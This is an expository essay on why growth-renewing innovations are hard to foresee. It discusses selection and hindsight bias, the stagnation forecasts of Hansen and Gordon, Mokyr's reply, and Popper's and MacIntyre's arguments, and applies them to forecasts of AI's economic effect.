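# Why the innovations that drive growth are hard to foresee: selection bias and economic forecasts of AI

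## How innovation renews growth, and what it means to foresee it

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Growth per person is the usual measure of how fast people become richer, and over long periods most of it comes from innovation, meaning new products, processes and ways of organising work. A forecast of growth decades ahead is therefore also a forecast of innovation, even if it doesn't mention innovation. A common method is to list the technologies already in view and estimate how much each will add. Critics object that such lists are always too short, because much growth comes from innovations that nobody has yet identified. This objection, called the unforeseen-innovation argument, is directly relevant to current estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to growth.

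### Productivity and the source of long-run growth

Productivity is output compared with the inputs that went into it. The simplest version, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. It has a weakness, which is that a worker who gets a second machine produces more per hour even if nobody has invented anything. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. Statisticians divide an index of output by an index of combined inputs, and in growth rates the division becomes, roughly, a subtraction:

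TFP growth ≈ growth of output − growth of combined inputs

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, leaving TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. Labour productivity rose 2.2%. More capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 points of that rise, a more skilled workforce 0.4, and TFP 0.8. From 1987 to 2025, TFP grew by an average of 0.9% a year and labour productivity by 2.0%.

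TFP is the usual measure of technical progress, but an imprecise one. It is the growth that remains after statisticians have accounted for inputs, so it also includes the effects of economies of scale and the movement of resources from less productive firms to more productive ones. It omits some of the gains from innovation, because the Bureau counts software and research spending as capital.

Adding inputs cannot sustain growth in output per person for long. People can work only so many hours, and adding more of the same kind of capital brings diminishing returns. A third computer on a desk, for example, adds less than the first. The economist Syverson (2026) describes productivity growth as, in effect, the speed limit on rising living standards.

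Historically, invention alone was not enough to sustain growth. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on that year's economics prize, Britain and Sweden saw almost no growth from the early 14th century to the early 18th, although those centuries had windmills, heavy ploughs and the printing press. Since the early 19th century, many industrial countries have grown by almost 2% a year, enough to double incomes over a working life. The historian Joel Mokyr, one of the laureates, argues that earlier inventors knew that a technique worked but not why, so they had little to build the next one on. Growth became sustained when inventions began to lead to further inventions. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this continuing supply matters in the modern economy. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new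 tasks after 1950, while machines and workers went on improving at their historical pace, essentially all TFP growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have disappeared.

### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a new technology lets an economy produce 10% more from the same inputs, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Productivity growth is about one percentage point a year higher during that decade. Once adoption is complete, growth returns to its earlier rate, though the economy remains 10% more productive than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect, by contrast, is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

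The table shows how far each kind of effect lifts an economy above the path it would follow if its productivity grew by 1.5% a year.

| Years after the technology arrives | Level effect: 10% gain spread over ten years | Growth effect: growth of 2.5% a year for good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 22% |
| 50 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 167% |

The columns match for the first decade, so a forecaster with only early data can't tell which one the economy is in. Forecasters face the same problem now with American labour productivity, which Syverson estimates grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted ten years, income per person would be 7% higher than otherwise, but four years of data can't show whether the faster growth would continue after that.

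Most great technologies of the past seem to have had level effects. Syverson reports that they raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, for a total gain of between a tenth and a third. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them visibly changed the long-run rate. The clearest growth effect on record came from the Industrial Revolution, which, according to Trammell and Korinek in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, raised world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year.

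The steady 2% growth rate may mean that big inventions matter less than people suppose. Or, as Jones suggests in slides for a talk on the same subject, the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. Steady growth would then be a series of level effects, with each technology adding to growth for a while and fading as the next takes over. This second reading remains a conjecture, because nobody can observe the American economy without electricity or computers. But it explains why the unforeseen-innovation argument has force. A forecaster who counts only the technologies already in use will see each of them fade and predict a slowdown, and the prediction will fail if replacements keep arriving.

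### How a mature sector slows and revives

The same pattern appears inside single industries. Mokyr distinguishes microinventions, which are small improvements to an existing technique, from macroinventions, which are radical breaks with it. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) summarises his view that small improvements to any one technique eventually dwindle, and that without macroinventions technical progress would become very slow. A mature sector is one that has used up most of its easy improvements. A growth-renewing innovation is one that restores or raises growth in such a sector, or in the whole economy.

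American steel is a well-measured case. In the older, vertically integrated mills, one plant took iron ore all the way to finished steel. Minimills instead melted scrap in an electric furnace. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed individual plants from 1963 to 2002. *The productivity impact of new technology*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of their study, reports that steel's TFP rose 28% between 1972 and 2002, against a median of 3% across sectors. Almost half of the industry's productivity growth traces directly to the minimill's entry. Part of this came from minimills taking market share from less productive plants, and part from competition driving the worst integrated mills out of business. By 2002, the surviving integrated mills were on average as productive as the minimills.

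The industry shrank by 35% and lost four in five of its jobs during this revival, so productivity can revive without an industry appearing to boom. The revival did not last. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Productivity growth craters in iron and steel mill industry* (2016) found that TFP growth in iron and steel mills fell from an average of 2% a year in the ten years to 1999 to 0.6% in the ten years to 2007. A level effect should produce this kind of slowdown once a new process has finished spreading, although the figures alone do not prove that this was the cause.

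Revival is easier to see in oil. American crude production fell for decades until shale development reversed the decline in 2008, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Poten's *U.S. Crude Oil Production Is Barreling On* (2025) reports that output rose from less than 5 million barrels a day that year to 13.8 million in September 2025. These figures measure output, not productivity, and the end of export restrictions in 2015 also contributed to the increase.

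Reviving one sector is not enough to revive the whole economy. If an industry accounts for 1% of all hours worked and its productivity growth rises by five percentage points, national productivity growth rises by about 0.05 points. To move the whole economy, an innovation has to reach many industries, as general purpose technologies do. These are technologies that firms use across many sectors, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and the computer is a later one. Syverson thinks AI is plausibly the newest.

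### Three things a forecaster may foresee

Foreseeing an innovation can mean predicting that the invention will exist, what people will use it for, or how large its economic effect will be. A growth forecast requires the last of these.

Leading scientists and businesspeople failed to anticipate the later uses and markets of the telephone, the transistor and the electronic computer even after these had been invented, as the economist Nathan Rosenberg points out in the Boston Fed article. Even someone who foresees a use may not foresee its economic effect, which depends on cost, on how much of the economy the use touches, and on complementary innovation, meaning the further inventions or reorganisation without which an earlier invention has little economic effect. The laser, for instance, could not carry telephone calls until optical fibre was available.

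A forecaster can foresee both an invention and its use and still misjudge its effect on a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that we should stop training radiologists because he expected software to read medical scans soon. That software now exists, yet Jones observes that there are more radiologists today than there were then, and that they earn more. His explanation is that reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's work, and automating some tasks in a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable.

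When an invention is said to have surprised everyone, some people may have foreseen the invention but not its effect. A list of failed predictions that mixes predictions about inventions with predictions about their effects will make foresight look worse, or better, than it was.

### Selection, survivorship and hindsight bias

Evidence about foresight comes from past cases, which can mislead in several ways. It helps to distinguish judgements made ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, from those made ex post, once the outcome is known.

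If 100 start-up technologies launch in the same year, and twenty years later 5 have succeeded and 95 have failed, the base rate of success is 5%. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases.

An analyst who lacks the full list uses the 20 technologies that a trade magazine profiled at launch. The editors favoured well-funded projects, and 4 of the 20 succeeded, so the analyst reports a success rate of 20%, four times the true rate. This is selection bias, the error of treating cases picked by a non-random process as if they represented all cases. The sample is biased even though it includes 16 failures.

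Now suppose the analyst interviews the founders of the five winners, the only ones still in business. Four of them remember experts dismissing their idea, so the analyst concludes that expert scorn is a promising sign. But the experts had also dismissed 76 of the 95 failures. In total, 4 of the 80 technologies they dismissed succeeded, as did 1 of the 20 they welcomed. Both rates are 5%, so the experts' opinion did not help predict success. The analyst's mistake is survivorship bias, the form of selection bias that arises when an observer sees only the cases that succeeded or lasted.

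Finally, even an analyst with complete records on all 100 technologies can misjudge how predictable the winners were. Investors at the time gave each technology about a 5% chance. The analyst, knowing which five won, sees obvious demand, able founders and good timing, and judges that their chances at launch must have been nearer 40%. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning what it was. The remedy is a forecast that someone wrote down before the outcome was known, since adding more cases will not remove the bias.

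The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes this question. If someone in 1970 had known that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century, would they have predicted that American growth would simply continue at 2%? Readers can test themselves on this question, though it is easy to answer yes today.

Survivorship bias and hindsight bias affect a reader of economic history in opposite ways. Reading only about the successful innovations that experts once mocked makes it seem that some unforeseen breakthrough always turns up. Hindsight bias makes the same breakthroughs seem like ones any competent observer would have foreseen.

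### From naming innovations to estimating growth

Economists disagree about whether the rich economies face stagnation, partly because they disagree about how much to allow for technologies that are new or still unknown. Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019), in *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, regard a credible estimate of new technologies' total effect on growth as difficult, if not impossible, so they examined professional forecasts instead. Forecasts of world growth for 2008 to 2018, made a decade earlier, were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, although forecasters who habitually left out innovations they could not foresee might be expected to predict too little growth. A financial crisis fell in that decade, so the error is weak evidence about innovation itself. But it does show that people who cannot name the next technology may still forecast too much growth, for instance by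 assuming that a good decade's growth will continue.

Forecasters can also predict a total without being able to name its parts. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of many thousands of similar houses, including those that burned, whereas economists have only a handful of general purpose technologies to study, most of which we know about because they succeeded. It is far from obvious that growth is enough like fire insurance for the same reasoning to work. It is also unclear whether we can infer anything about how much growth there will be from the difficulty of naming its future sources.

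## Forecasts of stagnation and the argument from unforeseen innovation

Economists who predict stagnation often point out that nobody can name the industries that will take over from the maturing ones. The usual reply, the unforeseen-innovation argument, has four steps:

1. Much past growth came from innovations whose importance people did not foresee.
2. The opportunities visible today are an unrepresentative sample of all opportunities. They lean towards extensions of existing products, which are easier to picture than products with no predecessor.
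3. A forecast that adds up the visible opportunities therefore understates growth.
4. So a short list of visible opportunities is weak evidence of stagnation.

The argument from unforeseen innovation starts from a claim about history, which records of past forecasts can support or undermine. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge at all, but the argument doesn't depend on a claim that strong. It concludes that failing to think of new industries is a poor reason to expect growth to stop, which leaves open whether growth will continue.

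### How much a short list should change a forecast

"Weak evidence" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Suppose a forecaster gives stagnation a probability of 30% and continued growth 70%. The forecaster then asks a panel of engineers to list promising new industries, and the list is short. If stagnation is coming, a short list is 95% likely, since there is little to find. If growth is going to continue, a short list is still 80% likely, because the panel will miss most of what matters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

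P(stagnation | short list) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%

The short list has changed the forecaster's estimate by about four percentage points. The table compares the short list with other results the forecaster might get. All the likelihoods are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood under stagnation | Likelihood under continued growth | Revised probability of stagnation |
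|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| A long list | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| A short list from a panel that usually spots new industries | 95% | 30% | 58% |
| Short lists from five independent panels | 77% | 33% | 50% |

Evidence is strong when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A short list would be strong evidence if panels using the same method had produced long lists before earlier periods of growth and short ones before slumps. Asking more panels helps less than the bottom row suggests, because engineers who read the same journals overlook the same things, so five of their lists may provide little more evidence than one.

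Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of stagnation at 70% for reasons unrelated to any list of foreseeable innovations, then raises it to 73% after seeing that the list is short. Disregarding the list only returns the estimate to 70%. The argument therefore works against pessimists whose case depends on the list, but the two best-known pessimists in American economics, Alvin Hansen and Robert Gordon, both had other reasons.

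### Hansen and the missing industries of the 1930s

Hansen, a Harvard economist, made the classic case for stagnation in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, when the United States had still not fully recovered from the Depression. In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, Hansen (1939) described secular stagnation, meaning stagnation that outlasts the business cycle, as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that leave a hard core of unemployment behind.

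Hansen reasoned that when households save, somebody has to spend a similar amount on new buildings and machines, or firms can't sell everything they can produce and workers lose their jobs. In the 19th century firms had invested to exploit inventions, to settle new territory, and to house and equip a growing population. Hansen attributed about 40% of capital formation in western Europe and about 60% in America in the later part of that century to population growth. He guessed that population growth and new territory together explained perhaps half of the century's new capital.

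Both outlets were closing. The American population grew by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing by only half that in the 1930s, and demographers expected the increase in the 1940s to be a third of what it had been in the 1920s. Technology was the only outlet left, and it would have to advance faster than in the past to keep everyone employed.

Hansen saw no reason to think that new industries were a thing of the past, but he also saw no reason to assume that another would offer investment opportunities as rich as those of the railway or the car. He said such industries had always arrived in leaps, and after one matured, it might take a long time for another of equal size to appear. Speaking in the 1930s, he told his audience that "nothing has emerged in the decade in which we are now living." He used this absence as evidence of stagnation, though his demographic argument would stand without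 it.

The stagnation Hansen forecast did not occur. Backhouse and Boianovsky's history of the idea, *Secular stagnation* (2016), describes how economists such as Hansen's student Paul Samuelson feared a new depression when military spending fell after the war, while Hansen soon grew more optimistic. By the late 1950s most economists had dropped the thesis and had come to associate a mature economy with affluence. Eichengreen (2015) judges in *Secular Stagnation* that later experience undermined Hansen's conjecture that attractive investments were running out.

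Post-war growth may have had causes besides unforeseen innovation. Demographers had not expected the baby boom, and the federal government became far larger. Hansen maintained in the 1950s that the growth could not have happened without federal spending. If he was right, he had predicted what would happen without a change of policy, and the policy changed. The economist William Fellner instead gave most of the credit to technical progress. George Terborgh, whose 1945 book was the main attack on the thesis at the time, argued that slower population growth and the closing of the frontier both dated from the 19th century and had caused no depression then. He did not appeal to future inventions.

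Hansen was forecasting unemployment, not slow technical progress. Alan Sweezy, an economist in his circle, stressed that stagnation meant idle factories and unemployed workers, and that technology had advanced rapidly during the 1930s. Hansen estimated that, with a stationary population, income per person could keep rising at its old pace with only half the old volume of investment. His forecast failed, but it is a weaker test of whether people can foresee productivity growth than its fame suggests.

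### Gordon's case for slow growth

Lawrence Summers revived the term secular stagnation in 2013, and like Hansen he meant a shortage of demand. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argues instead that innovation now contributes less to growth. In a 2017 debate with Mokyr, published by Knowledge at Wharton, Gordon put American growth at close to 4% a year from 1870 to 1970, about 3% from then until 2006, and 1.3% in the following decade. He attributes the growth in the first period to the "great inventions", above all electricity and the internal combustion engine.

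Gordon argues that the changes those inventions made possible could happen only once. Central heating and air conditioning brought homes to a comfortable temperature, and no later invention can do that again. Families moved from farms to cities, and cars replaced horses. Newborns once had a 25% chance of dying within a year, and medicine has removed nearly all of that risk, so very little is left to remove. This argument doesn't depend on what a forecaster can imagine, so it is much better than a short list of foreseeable inventions. Its weakness is that the limits apply to known needs. A limit on how comfortable a house can be does not limit the value of goods that people don't yet want because nobody has invented them.

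Gordon thinks computers had most of their effect on productivity between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. By 2017 American offices, schools, hospitals and shops worked much as they had ten years earlier. A draft by Backhouse and Boianovsky lists further evidence he has used, including the falling share of workers that new businesses employ. Official figures fit his account of the period. According to MIT Work of the Future's *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, American productivity grew by more than 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005 and at half that rate afterwards. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, output would have been about $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019.

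Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) cite work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors showing that each researcher contributes less progress than before in fields from computer chips to maize. Growth can continue if the number of researchers keeps rising, so the finding doesn't prove that stagnation is coming. But it is based on what research has delivered, so it avoids the sampling problem that makes lists of future industries weak evidence.

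Gordon's strongest point has nothing to do with invention. He identifies several "headwinds", slow-moving forces that hold back growth whatever engineers achieve. Bank Underground's *Back to the future* (2015) lists those he emphasised in 2014 as demographics, education, inequality and government debt. His 2017 forecast for the next 25 years shows how much work they do:

- Output per hour grows by 1.2% a year.
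- Baby boomers retire and fewer people of prime working age have jobs, so hours worked per person fall and output per person grows by only 0.8%.
- If inequality goes on rising as it has for 30 years, the income of the median person, the one in the middle of the distribution, grows by half of that, or 0.4%.

Over 25 years, those rates would raise output per hour by 35%, output per person by 22% and median income by 10%. Most of the bad news for the typical household comes from steps after the productivity forecast. The argument from unforeseen innovation doesn't apply to those steps; new inventions won't change how many people turn 65 next year, for example.

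Gordon had already made this point in August 2012, in a passage reproduced on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Even if innovation continued at the pace of the two decades before 2007, he wrote, six headwinds would drag growth down to half or less of the 1.9% a year that America had averaged since 1860. A reply to him would have to show that surprising inventions will arrive faster, or matter more, than they did before, not just that they will keep arriving. In 1938, Hansen had reached much the same conclusion as Gordon from the decline in population growth.

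### Mokyr's reply

Mokyr (2014), in *Secular Stagnation*, argues that innovation will speed up because science and technology advance each other, with new instruments leading to discoveries and discoveries to new techniques. Experimenters in the 17th century used the barometer and the vacuum pump to show that the atmosphere has weight and that a vacuum is possible, and early steam engines relied on both facts. Volta's battery of 1800 was mainly a laboratory tool for its first decades, and the chemistry it made possible led to the chemical industry. Better microscopes probably led to the germ theory of disease in the same way.

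Scientific instruments are far more powerful than they used to be. William Perkin discovered the first synthetic purple dye by luck in 1856, whereas materials scientists can now simulate a substance on a computer and look for the properties they want. Mokyr thinks that in the long run these indirect effects of computing on research may be far larger than its direct effects on output.

In the 2017 debate, Gordon answered that scientists had had such tools for 20 years and that many of the benefits had already arrived. This is a fair challenge, since productivity growth was slow for much of that time. Mokyr replies that the statistics miss much of what has improved. He says GDP was designed for an economy of steel and wheat and records little of the value of digital goods that cost almost nothing to copy. Gordon agrees that GDP misses a great deal but says that it always has. It never recorded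 the gain from streets free of horse manure or from infants who survived. Missing benefits can explain a slowdown only if the statistics now miss more than they used to. Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that they do, because the statistics capture new products less well when those products appear faster.

Neither economist settles that question, but it matters more for judging human welfare than for forecasting growth. If Mokyr is right about measurement, people are getting richer in ways GDP does not record, and Gordon's forecast of recorded growth could still be correct. Mokyr's answers on the headwinds also bear more on welfare than on recorded growth. He points out that retired people enjoy their leisure, which GDP does not count. But he adds that many people between 65 and 74 could work if institutions stopped discriminating against them, which would raise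 recorded growth. He finds no technological reason for a slowdown, so he sees institutions as the real danger to growth.

Mokyr comes closest to the unforeseen-innovation argument when he discusses jobs. He writes that our grandparents could not have made sense of a video-game designer or a cybersecurity expert, and he blames a similar "shortfall of imagination" for much of the current pessimism. But most of his 2014 essay is about things that already existed, such as genetic engineering, 3D printing and new materials, and he insists that many of the breakthroughs have already happened. He also told the Wharton audience that the past is not a very good guide to the future, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that growth will continue because it always has.

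### What past pessimists got wrong

In *The secular stagnation hypothesis*, a paper for the Bank of Italy, Pagano and Sbracia (2014) found that economists had warned of stagnation after every deep recession. These predictions were wrong because the pessimists underestimated technologies that already existed, not because they had bad theories or data or failed to predict the discovery of new technologies.

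Pagano and Sbracia repeated the finding in a later version, *The Productivity Slowdown and the Secular Stagnation Hypothesis*, and concluded that economists today should not undervalue information technology. They agree with part of Gordon's case, since they expect hours worked and education to contribute less to American growth over the next 20 to 50 years.

This damages the unforeseen-innovation argument as people usually state it. In the popular version, the forecaster's list is too short because the important items don't exist yet. Pagano and Sbracia's pessimists had the important items in front of them and gave them too little weight. The shortfall in any such forecast has two parts:

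forecast shortfall = underestimated effect of known technologies + effect of technologies not yet known

Suppose a forecaster expects known technologies to add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, but they add 1.3 and new inventions add another 0.1. The forecast is 0.9 points too low, and foreseeing every new invention would have corrected only 0.1 points of the error.

Hansen seems to fit the description. Speaking in Detroit, he named the car industry as one whose rapid growth had ended and said no industry of equal size had followed it. Gordon thinks the internal combustion engine and electricity kept driving growth until about 1970. If he is right, Hansen's audience already knew the technologies behind the next three decades of growth.

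The defensible premise is that much past growth came from innovations whose economic effect people underestimated, whether or not the innovations already existed. It is better supported than the popular version, but less follows from it. The length of the list of innovations no longer matters much, and each item has to be assessed separately. Eichengreen suggests asking how many sectors can use the technology and how much of the economy has to reorganise first.

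Leaving out a useful invention can only make a forecast too low, but a guess about the effect of a known technology can be too low or too high. Concluding that forecasts understate growth therefore requires evidence that forecasters tend to guess low. Pagano and Sbracia provide some, but only for people who predicted stagnation after a recession, who would be expected to guess low. Their sample excludes forecasters who overrated a new technology during a boom. Some pessimism has also been justified. By Gordon's figures, an economist who predicted in 1970 that American growth would slow would have been right.

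The popular version of the argument is stronger for long-range forecasts. Nobody in 1938 could have listed the transistor, which Bell Labs built nine years later, and a forecast to the end of the century would have been less accurate for omitting it. But most of the technologies that matter over ten or twenty years are probably already in use somewhere.

### Forecasts that were too high

Professional forecasters as a group have recently erred in the other direction, by predicting too much growth. Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara found that forecasts of world growth made ten years ahead were 1.2 percentage points too high. These forecasts were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. The error was smaller, at 0.7 points, for forecasts made three years ahead. The data cover 38 countries with about 90% of world output and come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters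 several times a year.

Because of the financial crisis, these eleven years are closer to one or two independent observations than to eleven, though the crisis may not be the whole explanation. Kose and colleagues also report that potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating, was about one percentage point lower worldwide in 2013–17 than a decade earlier. They attribute this to weak productivity, sluggish investment and slower growth in the working-age population. Forecasters could have foreseen the last of these, which is one of Gordon's headwinds.

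The forecasts also followed recent experience. Between 1998 and 2007, mostly good years, the average long-term forecast for world growth rose from 3% to 3.4%. By 2018, after a bad decade, it had fallen to 2.5%. If forecasters mostly project the recent past, they will expect too much after a boom and too little after a slump. That would explain both these errors and the gloomy predictions that Pagano and Sbracia found after recessions, without assuming any limit on what forecasters can imagine.

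This evidence refutes an inference that readers of the argument are likely to make, that growth forecasts are too low because forecasters miss important innovations. Raising the ten-year forecasts by half a point a year to allow for unforeseen innovation would have increased the average error from 1.2 points to 1.7. Adding up visible opportunities could still understate growth, since most of these forecasters were probably not using that method.

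### Gordon's forecast against the record so far

Gordon predicted productivity growth of 1.2% a year for the 25 years from 2017, about nine of which have passed. He was answering a question about productivity outside farming, which he took to have grown by only about half a percent a year since the recession, so he was predicting an improvement. For comparison, ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) gives average rates before and after 2007, and Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports the Labor Department's figure for 2024. The 2025 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the estimate for the period since mid-2022 is from Syverson, who published it in August 2026.

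| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2007 | 2.3% |
| 2007–2025 | 1.6% |
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 2.7% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Gordon's forecast, 2017–2042 | 1.2% |

Recent growth is well above the forecast. Gordon's rate amounts to about 30 percentage points of growth over the 25 years, before compounding, and four years at 2.2% account for nearly nine of them. For his forecast to hold, growth would have to average about 1% over the other 21 years, five of which are already past. That is possible, since productivity growth halved after 2005, when hardly anyone expected it to. But growth would have to slow from its current rate, whereas in 2017 the forecast required only a modest recovery.

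It doesn't follow that innovation has revived. RAND warns that a rise in output per hour can be a misleading sign of an economy's long-term prospects if it comes from a temporary surge in investment. TFP is the better guide, and its growth in 2025 was slightly below the average since 1987. Part of that year's productivity growth came from a more skilled workforce, although Gordon expected education, one of his headwinds, to reduce that contribution. A single year of TFP data is noisy. Still, the official figures so far show that Gordon's growth forecast was too low, but not that he was wrong about invention.

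Gordon has also bet on the question against Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who expects more from digital technology. Brynjolfsson wagered that productivity in American private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a geekway post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, reports that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory.

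## Whether future knowledge can be predicted

Gordon and Brynjolfsson could bet on productivity growth without naming the inventions that would decide the bet. Some philosophers think that nobody could have named them, because predicting an invention in full amounts to inventing it. If these philosophers are right, a list of future industries will always have gaps. That would leave open whether growth itself is unpredictable.

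### Popper's argument

Popper's target was not economic forecasting. He used the word historicism for the view that history follows laws or patterns from which we can work out its future course. His main example was Marx, who thought that capitalism must give way to socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper condensed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out:

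1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper thought step 2 was nearly self-evident. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow." He conceded that this was not a logical proof but said he had one, which he published in 1982. According to the preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof shows that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results."

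The argument is roughly that no one can predict today what they will first learn later. Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday. To give the answer on Monday, it would have to finish the calculation by Monday, and then the answer would not be new on Friday. An outsider with a faster computer could predict the result, just as a laboratory with an unpublished discovery can predict what its rivals will know next year. But Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies, and humanity has no better-informed outsider to consult.

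His argument applied to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. Economists could still test a theory by predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. The argument therefore applies to a forecast of productivity in 2060, but hardly at all to a forecast of how many Americans will turn 65 next year.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, a hub and an axle. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

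MacIntyre called this kind of event radical conceptual innovation. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists it with three other sources of unpredictability in human affairs from the book: people's inability to predict some of their own decisions, the game-like character of social life, and pure chance. MacIntyre accepted that modest predictions were possible and even necessary for a good life. Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, treats MacIntyre's emphasis on unpredictability as part of a long campaign against rule by managers and technical experts.

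The history of the wheel suggests that predicting an invention amounts to making it only if the prediction includes the solution. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the first wheels date from about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals. Imagining a rolling cylinder was easy, but attaching a stable platform to it was hard. Centuries earlier, someone could have predicted a cart that rolls on round objects without knowing how to attach the platform.

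Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, retells the wheel story in *The Black Swan*, in a passage quoted by Holbo (2009), in *Futures Past*. Taleb connects it with a result in statistics, the law of iterated expectations:

average value, as judged today, of tomorrow's forecast = today's forecast

Suppose a company gives a new drug a 50% chance of working. Tomorrow's trial results will change that to either 90% or 10%, which the company considers equally likely. The average is 50%, as the law of iterated expectations requires. The company expects to learn something from the trial, but it doesn't yet know which result it will get. Holbo compares Taleb's argument to a paradox in Plato's *Meno* that nobody can inquire into anything, and suspects that both exaggerate a sound idea.

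Under the law, forecasters who expect unforeseen inventions to raise their growth estimates by an average of 0.3 percentage points over the next decade should add the 0.3 points now. Anyone who accepts the unforeseen-innovation argument therefore has a reason to estimate the effect of such innovation, however roughly, and no reason to give up forecasting. The estimate will be a judgement because, as one commenter on Holbo's post objects, the law is valid only in "small-world" settings, and economists can't list every possible invention.

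### Questions nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we cannot foresee even the questions that future scientists will ask. Every question presupposes some knowledge. Someone who asks how many transistors will fit on a chip must already know that transistors exist. Answers to today's questions bring new concepts, and these make new questions possible, so nobody can write out the full research agenda of the next century.

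Rescher's point matters more for science than for the economy. People wanted cheap light and a cure for infected wounds for thousands of years before anyone knew of electrons or bacteria. A forecaster could have said that inventions meeting these wants would be valuable, even without being able to ask the scientific questions behind the solutions. The point applies most strongly to products that meet wants nobody has yet, as with protection against computer viruses in 1900.

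### Objections and replies

David Gordon, a philosopher at the Mises Institute, thinks that Popper's conclusion follows only from a definition. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he points out that "future knowledge" here means things people will know later but don't know now. Nobody can have such knowledge today, but only because anything correctly predicted would no longer count as future knowledge. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the answers you don't know. That reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any answers the students don't know. The same objection can apply to Samuel Brittan's praise for Popper's book, which its publisher, Routledge, quotes. Brittan credits the book with ending all futurology because the knowledge that will shape the future is "by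 definition" still missing.

Popper argued only that if knowledge grows, we cannot have tomorrow's knowledge today. Whether it will keep growing is a question of fact, and saying that it will is a forecast about history. Gordon is confident that it will, but denies that logic can establish this. Popper's argument therefore supports the unforeseen-innovation argument less than it might seem to. Only the historical record, not logic, can support the claims that important inventions are on the way and that past growth came from inventions people failed to foresee.

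In a passage from *Future Babble* that appears in *I can calculate the movement of the stars but not the madness* (2013), the journalist Dan Gardner writes that many failed predictions have strengthened Popper's case since the 1930s. Failed predictions are evidence that forecasting is difficult, but they can't strengthen a logical proof. A collection of failures without a count of the successes is also a biased sample.

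The philosopher of science Peter Urbach argued in a 1978 paper that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. The weak point in the five-step version is the move from step 2 to step 3. An unpredictable factor can strongly influence an outcome without making the outcome unpredictable. Suppose known technologies will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and unpredictable ones will add between zero and one point. A forecaster can't give an exact figure but can still say that growth will be between 1.5% and 2.5%. New knowledge limits how precise the forecast can be, and whether it is precise enough depends on what it is for.

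McDonough defends Popper on narrower ground, as a critic of people who claim that one era *must* give way to another. Malthus predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much farmers would later learn about growing food. Capitalists could learn from Marx's books where their system was weak and try to repair it. To show that an outcome is inevitable, a forecaster has to rule out every discovery that might prevent it, and nobody can list those discoveries in advance. This also answers David Gordon's suggestion that, even if Popper is right, we might still be able to know that capitalism is doomed.

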